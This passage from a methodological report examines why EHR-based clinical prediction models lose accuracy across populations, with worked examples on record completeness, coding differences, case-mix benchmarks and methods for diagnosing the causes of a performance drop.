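Whether the Danish or the VA histories are less complete depends on the type of care and the period. The Danish histories start earlier and are almost twice as long, so they might show a hospital stay from 1985 that no VA record could contain. But they omit the records of family doctors, who handle most patient contacts in Denmark, so they can miss diabetes that a VA record might show. The VA histories include primary care but can miss care that the VA did not pay for.

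Dividing the median number of codes by the median length gives about one code per year in Denmark and 16 in the VA data. This difference could mislead the Danish model in at least two ways. A diabetes code in Denmark means that a hospital recorded the disease, whereas a VA code may come from a routine check-up, so the average VA patient with the code may be less ill. The model also learned from the gaps between diagnoses, and a three-week gap is unusual in Denmark but ordinary in the VA data. Both would be measurement differences of the kind Luijken and colleagues simulated, although nobody has tested whether they caused this drop in performance.

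Eight times as many codes do not hold eight times as much information. Only 32.4% of VA patients with a pancreatic cancer code also appeared in the VA's cancer registry, where trained staff check each case. Some of the other codes were errors or came from screening visits or past history, and others belonged to patients whose cancer was treated outside the VA. The study excluded patients who had a code but no registry entry, because their cancer could not be confirmed. That made the outcomes more reliable, but it probably also removed some of the veterans with the most fragmented care.

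### What retraining recovered

Training a new model on VA data raised the AUC from 0.710 to 0.775, recovering 38% of the drop. That part of the loss came from weights that did not suit the VA data. The remaining gap of 0.104 could mean that veterans are harder to rank, that their records are less informative, or that the new model had too few examples. The VA data contained about one-seventh as many usable cancer cases as the Danish data.

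A later VA model suggests that the shortage of examples mattered. Zheng, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, had 18,126 cancer cases for model development and added drug records. Both teams also trained versions without data from the last three months before diagnosis, when symptoms such as jaundice may already point to the cancer. These versions had the following AUCs for cancer within 36 months:

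| Population and study | Inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark, Placido and colleagues | Diagnoses | 0.83–0.84 |
| VA, Placido and colleagues | Diagnoses | 0.76 |
| VA, Zheng and colleagues | Diagnoses | 0.789 |
| VA, Zheng and colleagues | Drugs | 0.763 |
| VA, Zheng and colleagues | Diagnoses and drugs | 0.822 |

The first row is a range because the 2023 paper gives both figures. A model for veterans came close to the Danish result when it had drug records and more cases, so veterans are probably not much harder to rank by risk than Danes. Zheng and colleagues argue that drug records help because billing rules distort diagnosis codes more than prescriptions. Drug records may also fill gaps, since a prescription for metformin suggests diabetes even if the diagnosis is missing.

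However, the two VA studies are not fully comparable, because Zheng and colleagues counted only the most common, aggressive form of pancreatic cancer and sampled patients differently. Their evaluation group had a median of 83 diagnosis codes over eight years, compared with 188 over 12 years in the earlier sample from the same data warehouse, so measures of record density depend partly on how researchers select patients and extract their data. Zheng and colleagues trained and tested their model only on VA patients, so its performance elsewhere is unknown.

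### A model of 1,000 diseases moves from Britain to Denmark

Shmatko and colleagues adapted a language model design to medical histories. A language model predicts the next word from the words before it. Their model, Delphi-2M, uses a person's past diagnoses and the age at each one to estimate the rate of every disease that could come next. They trained it on 402,799 volunteers in UK Biobank.

The model was tested in Denmark on the histories of 1.93 million people aged 50 to 80, using its predictions for the year that followed a one-year gap. The average AUC was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in a similar test in UK Biobank. The British figure may be slightly too high, because most people in that test had also contributed earlier data to the training set. The model predicted mostly the same diseases well in both countries, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two sets of AUCs.

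Delphi-2M lost about 10% of its AUC above 0.5, compared with 45% for the Danish cancer model. One likely reason is that the team made the Danish data resemble the British data by converting the codes, dropping any that UK Biobank lacked, and keeping only the first occurrence of each disease. Someone with diabetes therefore has one diabetes entry, whether doctors recorded the disease twice or 200 times. Keeping only first occurrences removes much of the kind of density difference that separated the Danish and VA histories.

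It also discards information about how many times a person has had an illness. Degui Zhi, a bioinformatics researcher in Houston, said in Scientific American's *New AI Tool Predicts Which of 1,000 Diseases Someone May Develop* that this number matters for predicting a person's health.

The two results also differ because the Delphi-2M figure is an average over hundreds of diseases, so the AUC may have fallen by much more than 0.02 for some diseases and risen for others. A model with an AUC of 0.69 also has less room to fall than one with 0.88, since an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

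### Learning which records a person has

UK Biobank combines hospital, family doctor, cancer and death records with participants' self-reports. Some sources are missing for some participants and periods, which removes many diagnoses at once. Delphi-2M isn't given a list of each participant's sources, but it can infer them from the diagnoses. For example, most diagnoses of septicaemia (a severe infection of the blood) come from hospital records, whereas self-reports and family doctors' records contain mostly common diseases. A diagnosis typical of hospital records therefore indicates that the dataset includes the participant's hospital records.

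The model learned this pattern. For diseases found only in hospital records, it predicted rates about ten times as high in people who had other hospital records as in people who had none. For septicaemia, which hospitals diagnose in 93% of cases, the predicted rate was eight times as high. Part of the difference is real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues conclude that some of it comes from gaps in the data.

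Gaps in hospital records can make a real difference in risk look larger than it is. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 people but hospital records for only half of them. In each half, 60% have been in hospital before and have a 1% risk of septicaemia in the coming year, while the other 40% have a 0.5% risk. Septicaemia appears only in hospital records.

| Group in the home dataset | People | Recorded cases | Apparent risk |
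|---|---|---|---|
| Has an earlier hospital code | 3,000 | 30 | 1.0% |
| Has no hospital code | 7,000 | 10 | 0.14% |

The second group mixes 2,000 people who have never been in hospital with 5,000 whose hospital records are missing. None of the septicaemia among those 5,000 is in the data, so a twofold difference in risk looks sevenfold. A model that learns the sevenfold difference will perform well in this dataset, achieving an AUC of 0.73 and predicting the right number of recorded cases.

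Suppose the model moves to a country with equally healthy people and hospital records for everyone. Of 10,000 people there, 6,000 have a hospital code, and 60 of them get septicaemia, as do 20 of the 4,000 without one. The model predicts only about six cases among those 4,000, and its AUC falls to 0.58. Its performance drops because the new records are more complete. This is another example of informative presence, but here the signal comes from a whole data source instead of a single test.

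The Danish registry resembles the second country in this example because it covers hospital care for the whole population. If Delphi-2M relied heavily on its source patterns, diseases that appear mainly in hospital records should have lost more AUC in Denmark than other diseases. Comparing the drops in AUC by record source would be a simple way to check this.

Moritz Gerstung, one of the researchers, said in sciencenews.dk's *A ChatGPT for your health* that the Danish result shows the model learned real features of biology and healthcare, "not just the quirks of a dataset". The small average drop in AUC supports this claim, but the model could still badly underestimate the risk for people without a hospital code.

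### Differences in coding

Coding differences can look like incomplete records. If a hospital never uses a code that a model relies on, every patient there has a zero for it, just as if the hospital had failed to record the condition. *Standard Vocabularies to Improve Machine Learning Model Transferability* tested models that detect infections acquired during healthcare. Of the data elements in the training set, 45% did not exist in the second health system. Grouping related codes reduced the drop in AUC by 51% on average.

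*Large language models improve transferability of electronic health record-based predictions across countries* (Kirchler, Ferro and colleagues, 2026) presents GRASP, a prediction model that addresses the same problem with a language model. The language model turns the description of each code into a list of numbers, so that codes with similar meanings get similar numbers. GRASP can then use foreign codes that were not in its training data. The team trained it on UK Biobank to predict 21 diseases and death, then applied it without further training to FinnGen, a Finnish research project, and to Mount Sinai, a New York health system.

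The comparison used the C-index, a version of the AUC that accounts for when events happen, to measure how much each model improved on predictions from age and sex alone. In UK Biobank, GRASP improved the C-index by 0.081, and an otherwise similar model that started with random numbers for each code improved it by 0.069. GRASP's advantage was larger outside Britain. In Finland, its average improvement was 88% larger than that of models without language information, and in New York it was 47% larger.

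Because the models used the same patients and records, neither completeness nor case mix can explain GRASP's advantage. The New York patients had the thinnest records, averaging 19 different medical concepts each, compared with 39 in Finland. That might be why GRASP helped less in New York, but two sites are too few to tell. Burian's 2025 master's thesis, *Efficient contextual embeddings to improve the transferability of disease trajectory projections*, used a similar method to move a version of Delphi from Britain to Finland, and that version outperformed the original.

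*Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders* (Hegselmann, von Arnim and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring how much missing codes reduce performance. The team applied a model trained on Stanford's records to UK Biobank, where it could use only 16% of the distinct codes. Its average AUC over mortality, hospitalisation and new diagnoses was 0.736, compared with 0.751 for a general language model that could use every code. Limiting the language model to the same 16% lowered its AUC by only 0.008, to 0.743, possibly because many of the excluded codes were rare or overlapped with others.

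However, Hegselmann and colleagues fitted a new final prediction step on UK Biobank data in each case, so their result measures how much information the missing codes held. It does not show how badly an unchanged model would perform without those codes.

### Other models that cross borders

Most recent tests also allow some local training. In *Bridging the EHR Divide*, Zhang (2026) trained models on insurance claims from 3.99 million people in Taiwan, which cover many providers, and then adapted them to MIMIC-IV, a dataset of records from an American hospital. The table compares the AUCs of these models with those of models that were not pretrained and models pretrained on MIMIC-IV itself.

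| Outcome | No earlier training | Earlier training in Taiwan | Earlier training on MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.625 | 0.633 | 0.637 |
| Death within 90 days | 0.888 | 0.914 | 0.924 |
| Hospital stay of at least 7 days | 0.785 | 0.833 | 0.855 |

The Taiwanese data provided about two-thirds to three-quarters of the benefit of local data. In a second American dataset, with only 32 local training examples per task (16 with the outcome and 16 without), Zhang beat the best published results for all five diseases tested. The results were weaker for admission to intensive care and for readmission, which depend more on how a hospital works. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) also reports good results in a new health system from a few local examples, although more than 20% of the codes did not match until the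 researchers aligned them.

*Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports on a model that was trained using German diagnosis codes and then applied unchanged to MIMIC-IV and CoMMpass, a research cohort. Its AUC for kidney disease was 0.694 in MIMIC-IV and 0.668 in CoMMpass, while its performance for heart disease and infections declined. Kidney disease shows up directly in common blood tests, so a model that uses test results may depend less on whether a doctor entered a diagnosis.

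### How much of each drop comes from incomplete records

The proportions of men in the Danish and VA data were very different, but this probably explains little of the Danish cancer model's drop in performance. In Denmark, men made up about half of both the patients with the cancer and those without it, so sex alone had an AUC of 0.50. In the VA data, the AUC for sex alone was 0.555, calculated with the formula for a binary predictor, which should have made veterans slightly easier to rank. The difference in sex mix could still have reduced performance somewhat, because half of the patient histories used to train the model were from women.

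Differences in age may matter more than differences in record quality. A national registry includes many young people, who almost never get pancreatic cancer, so a model can easily rank them below older patients who do. If the VA sample had fewer young people, the AUC would fall even with perfect records.

The AUC also measured something slightly different in each country. Placido and colleagues cut off each patient's history at several points and scored each shortened history separately. A patient with 188 codes can supply many more shortened histories than one with 22, so frequent users of care probably counted for more in the VA result.

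For Delphi-2M, the main alternative explanation is the lack of Danish data on weight, smoking and alcohol. Training had partly prepared the model for this gap, because the team placed these data at random ages in the training histories and the model often made predictions before they appeared. UK Biobank volunteers are also wealthier and better educated than the general population, whereas the Danish data cover everyone in the age group.

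The exact share of either drop caused by differences in data completeness is unknown. For the cancer model, retraining recovered 0.065 of the 0.169 drop, but retraining corrects for every kind of mismatch at once, including differences in coding and patients, so completeness could explain very little of the drop or most of it. For Delphi-2M, incomplete Danish records lowered performance by at most 0.02 on average, unless something else about Denmark made prediction easier and offset part of a larger loss.

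A more informative test would be to remove the primary care codes from the VA histories, keep only the first occurrence of each disease, and apply a Danish model trained on first occurrences. If the AUC rose well above 0.71 even though the VA records now held less information, the mismatch between the two record systems would explain much of the original drop.

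## Detecting a performance drop and finding its cause

A hospital that suspects incomplete records are reducing a model's performance can start by comparing performance across levels of record continuity. It can then score the same patients on fuller records to see whether the missing entries are responsible. If it has no fuller records, it can delete entries from complete records elsewhere and measure how much performance drops. Statistical benchmarks for case mix are useful later, but they are easy to misread when records are incomplete.

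### Performance at each level of continuity

AUC and calibration do not show whether a model leads to better decisions. Net benefit does, by counting the patients whom the model correctly selects for treatment and subtracting a penalty for those it selects unnecessarily:

Net benefit = true positives ÷ n − (false positives ÷ n) × t ÷ (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the risk at which doctors would treat. If doctors start a preventive drug when a patient's risk reaches 8%, they accept 11.5 unnecessary treatments for each patient treated correctly, so each false positive cancels 0.087 of a true positive.

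The table shows the results of applying the heart failure model built on complete records to the mixed population described earlier, in which the capture rate is 80% for 200 patients and 25% for 800. All outcomes are known.

| | Well recorded | Poorly recorded | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.660 | 0.550 | 0.572 |
| Calibration intercept (ideal 0) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Calibration slope (ideal 1) | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
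| Net benefit of the model | 0.035 | 0.011 | 0.016 |
| Net benefit of treating everyone | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.022 |

In the well-recorded group, using the model is better than treating everyone, but in the poorly recorded group it is worse. With the opposite mix, 800 well-recorded patients and 200 poorly recorded ones, the pooled net benefit would be 0.031. The hospital would conclude that the model works, although the poorly recorded fifth of its patients would be better off if doctors treated all of them instead of using the model.

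Each measure can miss a problem that another reveals. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* tested a model of lung inflammation after radiotherapy on 100 new patients. The AUC barely changed, from 0.708 to 0.718, but the calibration intercept was −1.043, so the actual odds of inflammation were about a third of the predicted odds.

Averages across settings can be just as misleading. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes how a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg performed in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. On average, the model predicted only 2% more clots than occurred. But the confidence interval ran from 21% too few to 32% too many, and the studies differed in their patients and in how common clots were.

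Many validation studies already report results by patient group. For example, Teeple (2023) took a model that predicts death within six months of a hospital stay and evaluated it separately by age, race, ethnicity, insurance and socioeconomic status. Researchers can also report results by record continuity if they have claims data or an algorithm that estimates it.

The groups need to be large. In the example, the well-recorded group has only 20 cases, so the 95% confidence interval for its AUC is about 0.55 to 0.77, compared with 0.51 to 0.59 for the poorly recorded group. The difference between the groups is 0.11, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.23, so a study of 1,000 patients could easily miss a serious loss of performance. With 10,000 patients, the interval for the difference would be 0.07 to 0.15.

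A multilevel model can make estimates for small groups more stable by using information from the other groups. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019), in *The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, simulated 40 centres with 200 patients each. Their method reduced the random variation in each centre's estimated AUC from a standard deviation of 0.048 to 0.023, but it also pulled the estimates towards the average. The weakest centre had a true AUC of 0.664, which the method overestimated by 0.051 on average. This is a drawback when the purpose is to find the weakest group. The method also needs about ten groups or more, so it suits comparing many clinics better than comparing two levels of continuity.

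Results within each group also omit comparisons between groups. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014) argue in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data* that the AUC within each centre matters most when each centre decides whom to treat. But high- and low-continuity patients often attend the same hospital and compete for the same places in a prevention programme. The hospital then also needs to know how often the model ranks a poorly recorded case above a well-recorded non-case. In the example, this happens slightly less than half the time.

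### Scoring the same patients twice

Results by continuity level show where a model performs poorly but not why. A hospital that can link its EHR to claims can look for the cause by scoring the same patients with and without the claims data. It can also compare each set of scores with the outcomes recorded in the EHR and with the fuller outcomes in the linked data. The next table makes these comparisons for the mixed population, assuming as before that the EHR captures 60% of heart failure stays in the well-recorded group and 25% in the other group.

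| Predictors from | Outcomes from | AUC | Observed ÷ expected events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full records | Full records | 0.700 | 1.00 |
| EHR alone | Full records | 0.572 | 1.44 |
| Full records | EHR alone | 0.686 | 0.32 |
| EHR alone | EHR alone | 0.597 | 0.46 |

With full outcomes, switching from full to EHR-only predictors lowers the AUC by 0.128, which is the real loss. With full predictors, switching to EHR-only outcomes lowers the AUC by 0.014, although the model predicts as well as before. A hospital without linked data would see only the last row, so it would underestimate the loss of AUC and conclude that the model overestimates risk when the model actually underestimates it.

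Lin's slides compared scores from partial and full predictors, and Kar and colleagues compared partial and full outcomes. A study that made both comparisons with one trained model could fill in the whole table.

Scoring the same patients twice also gives more precise results than comparing two groups. *Prognostic value of 48-h reassessment of a laboratory-derived frailty index* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on the same 328 patients with sepsis. The AUCs were 0.774 (confidence interval 0.717–0.827) and 0.720 (0.662–0.778), so the intervals overlapped widely. But when the team repeatedly resampled the patients and compared both models on each sample, the difference was 0.054, with an interval of 0.017 to 0.092. A hospital could use the same method to compare scores from partial and full records, so it may need to link records for only a sample of its patients.

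Fuller records may help some patient groups more than others. Teeple (2023) argues in *Missingness and Equity of Clinical Model Predictive Performance* that social forces such as racism shape health data, and that missing data are one sign of this. The comparison of partial and full records should therefore also include results for each patient group.

### Thinning complete records

Hospitals without linked data can work in the opposite direction, by making complete records as sparse as their own. The procedure has four steps:

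1. Estimate the capture rate of each important condition in the target population, for example from published studies of similar hospitals.
2. Take patients with nearly complete histories, such as people with continuous insurance claims, who were not used to train the model.
3. Delete entries until the capture rates match those in the target population, but keep all the outcomes.
4. Apply the unchanged model before and after the deletions, and repeat the process many times to average out chance.

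If the model's AUC falls from 0.70 to 0.55 after thinning and is also 0.55 in the target population, missing records are enough to explain the drop. If the AUC in the target population is 0.50 instead, something else must account for the remaining 0.05. A match does not prove that missing records caused the drop, because other differences could cancel out or happen to produce a drop of the same size.

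The result depends on whether the analyst deletes related entries independently or together. Suppose that everyone with diabetes in the heart failure example takes insulin, and the model counts a patient as diabetic if either the diagnosis or the drug is in the record. If the analyst deletes 75% of diagnoses and, independently, 75% of insulin records, 44% of people with diabetes still have at least one of the two entries, and the AUC is 0.59. In practice, a patient treated elsewhere is usually missing both. If the analyst deletes the two entries together, only 25% of people with diabetes still have either one, and the AUC is 0.55.

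Emily Getzen, Qi Long and colleagues explained their 2023 study of intensive care data in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. They used a medical knowledge graph, a map of which diagnoses, drugs and tests belong together, to remove related entries as a group. They varied the amount of missing data to imitate different levels of access to care. Missing data harmed disease prediction more when they removed related entries together than when they deleted entries at random. The harm was also greater for groups with less access to care, and the models that predicted hypertension and diabetes did worse for Black patients than for white patients.

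Getzen and Long describe their results as showing how training on incomplete records affects models. A hospital that imports a model trained on more complete records needs a slightly different experiment, one that deletes entries only from the test records. The same deletion method would work for both experiments.

Weber's plan to split national claims by provider group would also remove related entries together. If the analyst keeps only one hospital's claims, the record of the 70-year-old woman in the earlier example keeps her heart attack but loses her diabetes diagnosis, metformin and heart scan. The analyst doesn't need to guess which entries belong together, because the claims are already grouped by provider. But claims usually lack test results, so this approach cannot test a model that relies on blood pressure or blood sugar values.

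Splitting records by provider simulates the data missing when patients receive care elsewhere, but not the data missing because care never happened. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* describes two other patterns. Patients with limited access to care may have no annual check-ups, which an analyst could simulate by deleting check-ups and the tests done at them. Guidelines written for one group may also lead doctors to test other groups less often, which an analyst could simulate by deleting particular tests in the groups that doctors tend to overlook.

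Yu and Zhou (2015) used thinning for another purpose in *Benefits of applying a proxy eligibility period when using electronic health records*. They started with patients who had chronic lung disease and 12 months of follow-up, assumed that their records were complete, and compared estimates of healthcare use and outcomes under different amounts of missing encounter data. Their study didn't involve a prediction model, but the design would apply directly to one.

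### Benchmarks for case mix

An AUC can fall in a new population simply because the patients are more alike. Vergouwe, Moons and Steyerberg proposed two reference values in 2010 to separate this effect from that of unsuitable model weights. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, explain how to calculate them:

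- The model-based AUC is the AUC that the model would have in the new population if its predicted risks were correct. The analyst uses each patient's predicted risk to generate an artificial outcome, calculates the AUC, and repeats this at least 100 times.
- The refitted AUC is the AUC after the analyst re-estimates the model's weights on the new population.

If the observed AUC is lower than at development but close to the model-based AUC, researchers usually conclude that case mix caused the drop. If the observed AUC is well below the model-based AUC, the model's weights are probably wrong for the new population.

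Nieboer and colleagues built a model to predict death within six months of a brain injury and tested it on patients from 14 other studies. Its AUC at development was 0.71. Three of the results show how the reference values work:

| Study | Observed AUC | Model-based AUC | Refitted AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| HIT II | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The AUC fell slightly in both SLIN and HIT II, but for different reasons. The SLIN patients were more alike than those used for development, so even correct predictions would have given an AUC of only 0.69. The HIT II patients were more varied and should have been easier to rank by risk, but the model's weights fit them poorly. In APOE, the predictors were more strongly related to death than the model's weights implied.

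A change in AUC, or the lack of one, can therefore be misleading without these reference values. In one of Nieboer and colleagues' simulations, the AUC was 0.92 in both populations, but the model-based AUC in the new population was 0.96. The patients there were more varied, which would have raised the AUC if the predictors' effects had not also been weaker.

Van Klaveren, Gönen and colleagues (2016), in *A new concordance measure for risk prediction models in external validation settings*, replaced the artificial outcomes with a direct calculation, which they call model-based concordance. For a model that predicts a yes/no outcome, the definition gives this formula:

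Model-based concordance = Σ sᵢⱼ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) ÷ Σ pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)

The sums cover every ordered pair of different patients, i and j, and pᵢ is the predicted risk of patient i. The term pᵢ(1 − pⱼ) is the probability that patient i has the outcome and patient j does not, if the predicted risks are correct. The term sᵢⱼ is 1 if patient i has the higher predicted risk, ½ if the two risks are equal, and 0 otherwise. The formula uses no observed outcomes.

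The calibrated version of the model-based concordance first corrects the predictions with the calibration intercept and slope from the new population. In the 2019 paper, van Klaveren and colleagues built a brain injury model on patients from European centres, with an expected AUC of 0.85. For patients from other parts of the world, the model-based concordance was 0.83 and the calibrated version was 0.78. By this method, case mix explains 0.02 of the drop and unsuitable weights explain 0.05.

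Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, recommend checking how similar the development and validation populations are before interpreting a model's performance. One method is to fit a membership model, which uses the predictors and the outcome to predict which population each patient comes from. An AUC near 0.5 means that the populations are hard to tell apart. For a model that diagnoses blood clots in the leg, the membership AUC was 0.56 for one validation dataset and 0.71 and 0.68 for two others. Debray and colleagues concluded that the first dataset tested little more than reproducibility, while the others tested transportability.

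Researchers also compare the linear predictor, the weighted sum of a patient's predictors before the model converts it into a risk. A smaller standard deviation means the patients are more alike, and a lower mean means their predicted risk is lower.

### Why missing codes look like a healthier population

All these methods use recorded predictors, so they cannot distinguish a population with little diabetes from one in which most diabetes is unrecorded. The next table compares the two possibilities. Each population has 1,000 patients, 60 of whom have a diabetes code, and the model was developed on complete records.

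| | Development population | Less diabetes, complete records | Same patients as at development, 25% capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with diabetes | 240 | 60 | 240 |
| Patients with a code | 240 | 60 | 60 |
| Mean of linear predictor | −2.46 | −2.78 | −2.78 |
| Standard deviation of linear predictor | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Model-based AUC | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.592 |
| Observed AUC | 0.700 | 0.592 | 0.550 |
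| Observed ÷ expected events | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.55 |

The model-based AUC is the same in the last two columns because the model makes the same predictions in both. Its predicted risks imply 64.5 cases, 15 of them with a code (23.3%), and 935.5 non-cases, 45 of them with a code (4.8%). The AUC formula for a yes/no predictor then gives ½ + (0.233 − 0.048)/2 = 0.592.

Missing codes cause the entire 0.150 drop in AUC in the last column. An analyst who used the benchmarks in the usual way would instead attribute 0.108 of the drop to case mix (0.700 − 0.592) and 0.042 to wrong coefficients (0.592 − 0.550). The hospital would then accept most of the loss as a natural result of treating patients who are more alike, although better records would recover all of it. It might also refit the model to recover the other 0.042, but the AUC would still be 0.550.

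A membership model would not reveal the mistake either. With equal numbers of patients from the development population and the population with 25% capture, its AUC is about 0.60. This correctly indicates that the two datasets differ, but not whether the difference is in the patients or in their records.

Calibration can help distinguish a healthier population from a poorly recorded one. The healthier population, with complete records, has as many events as the model predicts, while the poorly recorded population has 55% more, all among patients without a code. But an unmeasured risk factor, such as smoking, could produce the same pattern, and unrecorded events could hide the excess.

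The benchmarks work properly if the analyst has fuller records for at least some patients. The model-based AUC in the last column would be 0.700 if calculated from the full histories, the same as at development. This would show that the patients are as varied as before and that case mix explains none of the drop.

### Validation on patients with complete data

Researchers often validate a model only on patients who have all the necessary data, which can hide the problem altogether. In the heart failure example, validating only on patients with complete histories would give an AUC of 0.70 and perfect calibration, even in a hospital where most patients' histories are poorly recorded.

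A sepsis study by He and colleagues shows how strong this selection can be. Their index is the share of 23 routine blood tests that were abnormal on a patient's second day in intensive care. A model that combined the index with age, severity of illness and other predictors had an AUC of 0.710 in MIMIC-IV, the American hospital dataset. The team applied the unchanged model to a hospital in Chengdu, China, where its AUC was 0.774. Its average predicted risk of death within 28 days was 24.1%, close to the observed rate of 25.9%.

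However, the team required results from at least 17 of the 23 tests, and 379 of the 722 eligible patients in Chengdu had fewer. Another 15 lacked an initial measurement of lactate. The results therefore come from only 328 patients, who differed considerably from the other 394:

| | Included (328) | Excluded (394) |
|---|---|---|
| Average age | 61.7 | 66.9 |
| Average SOFA score (severity of organ failure) | 7.9 | 5.1 |
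| Average number of the 23 tests available on day two | 19.5 | 14.4 |
| Died within 28 days | 25.9% | 14.7% |

The included patients were sicker than the excluded patients, probably because doctors order more tests when they are worried. They closely resembled the development patients, who had met the same test requirement, in age, SOFA score and ventilator use, and both groups had a death rate of 25.9%. This similarity in case mix between the Chengdu and American hospitals applies only to patients who had enough tests, so it does not show that the hospitals treat similar patients overall.

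He and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show how well the model works for the excluded patients, but they could have obtained at least a rough estimate. Of these patients, 324 had too few tests but did have a lactate measurement. The index is a proportion, so it doesn't need all 23 tests. If the other predictors were available, the team could have calculated each patient's risk from the existing tests and reported the AUC and calibration for this group separately. The index would be less reliable with fewer tests, but a hospital using the model would have the same problem.

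Requiring complete data can also change the racial and ethnic make-up of a study. Tatonetti and colleagues examined common filters in four clinical databases out of concern that the filters introduce this bias.

### Dividing a drop among several causes

Before attributing a drop to the patients or their records, researchers need to rule out simpler explanations. Lasko and colleagues describe a sepsis model from Epic, a large EHR vendor, whose performance fell at a new site partly because researchers there had defined sepsis more carefully. A model can also fail on complete records if two hospitals use different codes for the same blood test or report it in different units.

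If several real differences remain, the analyst can change one at a time and measure its effect. Suppose the heart failure model moves to a hospital where 12% of patients have diabetes, instead of 24%, and the EHR captures 25% of diabetes diagnoses. The risks with and without diabetes are unchanged. The AUC falls from 0.700 to 0.537, but the share of the drop due to each cause depends on which one the analyst changes first.

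| Order of changes | Drop due to case mix | Drop due to missing codes |
|---|---|---|
| Case mix, then missing codes | 0.052 | 0.111 |
| Missing codes, then case mix | 0.013 | 0.150 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.033 | 0.130 |

Missing codes reduce performance less when fewer patients have diabetes, and a change in diabetes prevalence matters less when most cases are unrecorded, so the share of the drop attributed to each cause depends on which change is considered first. Averaging a cause's share over all possible orders gives its Shapley value, a game theory method for dividing a joint result fairly among its contributors. The range across orders is also useful alongside this single figure. Here, missing codes are the main cause in either order.

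This analysis is possible only because the true number of people with diabetes is known. An attribution method that uses only recorded data can separate a change in the predictors from a change in the risk for given predictor values. But missing codes alter both, so the method will divide their effect between the two, as the case-mix benchmarks do. Treating missing records as a separate cause requires linked records, a thinning experiment or an assumption about capture rates.

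Causal simulations can help identify why a model's performance drops in a new population. Fehr and colleagues drew a graph of the causes and consequences of cognitive impairment and used data from 1,737 people to estimate the strength of each link. They then simulated populations, changing one part of the graph at a time. In one population, the average age was 35 instead of about 74. In another, the share of people with a high-risk gene fell from 46.9% to 5%. They tested the same trained models in every population, so they could attribute each change in performance to a specific cause. Researchers could extend the method to missing records by adding a variable for whether a diagnosis appears in the electronic health record and assuming that this depends on both the disease and the patient's access to care. They could then lower the share of diagnoses that are recorded without changing anyone's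 health.

### Estimates from summary statistics

A hospital that cannot share patient records may be able to share summary statistics, such as the average age and the percentage of patients with each diagnosis. A developer can then weight the patients in the development data so that their statistics match the hospital's, and calculate the model's AUC with those weights. For example, if diabetes is less common at the hospital than in the development data, patients with diabetes count for less.

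How well this works with incomplete records depends on which totals the hospital provides. In the heart failure example, the true AUC at 25% capture is 0.550. The developer has complete records and would obtain these estimates:

| Totals from the hospital | Estimated AUC |
|---|---|
| 6% of patients have a diabetes code | 0.592 |
| 6% have a code, and 10% are hospitalised for heart failure | 0.585 |
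| 15% of cases and 5% of non-cases have a code | 0.550 |

When the method uses only the overall percentage of patients who have a code, it makes the same error as the model-based AUC, because it assumes that patients without a code in the new hospital are like those without a code in the development data. Adding the outcome rate helps slightly, but the weights still preserve the original strength of the link between diabetes codes and heart failure, because they change as little as possible while matching both figures.

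Separate percentages for cases and non-cases show that this link has weakened, which makes the estimate correct. The estimate would be only approximate for a model with many predictors, because the totals do not show how the predictors occur together. If the hospital's outcomes are also incomplete, the method estimates the apparent AUC rather than the true one.

A hospital that has not yet measured outcomes cannot provide separate percentages. For this situation, Fehr and colleagues cite a method by Steingrimsson and colleagues that also reweights the development patients to resemble the target population. With a single diabetes code as the predictor, this reweighting would again give 0.592.

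### Reporting missing data

Under TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for prediction models, authors should describe how they handled missing data and report performance in key subgroups. Reviewers using PROBAST+AI, a tool for judging a study's risk of bias, consider whether the researchers handled missing data appropriately. But EHR datasets usually code an unrecorded diagnosis as 0, so authors can report that no diagnoses are missing even if the EHR captures only a quarter of them.

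*Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* (TRIPOD-Cluster) is a related guideline for data from several hospitals, regions or studies. It explains that performance can vary with the patients and outcome rates in each cluster. For example, one heart disease model overestimated risk by very different amounts in different settings. Researchers could similarly report performance at each level of record continuity.

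*From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of artificial intelligence in women's reproductive health, recommends that authors describe when measurements were scheduled, how often practice differed from that schedule, and how much data is missing at each site and in each patient group. It also recommends that they compare models with and without predictors that reflect the recording process, such as the time since the last test, and check whether any improvement holds at centres with different recording habits.

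For EHR data, authors would also need to report an estimated capture rate for each major predictor and for the outcome. If they exclude patients with too little data, a table comparing included and excluded patients, like the one by He and colleagues, lets a hospital judge how many of its own patients the results cover. In Chengdu, the results covered fewer than half of the patients.

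## Selecting well-recorded patients and linking outside records

If incomplete records weaken a model, a hospital can build the model only on patients whose records are fairly complete, or it can link its EHR to records held by insurers and other providers. Selecting patients is much easier because it needs nothing beyond the EHR, but only linkage adds information about patients whose records are poor.

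### Building a model on high-continuity patients

Lin and colleagues selected the 20% of patients with the highest predicted continuity. The average capture rate for these patients was 60% in North Carolina and 79% in Massachusetts, compared with 17% and 34% for everyone else.

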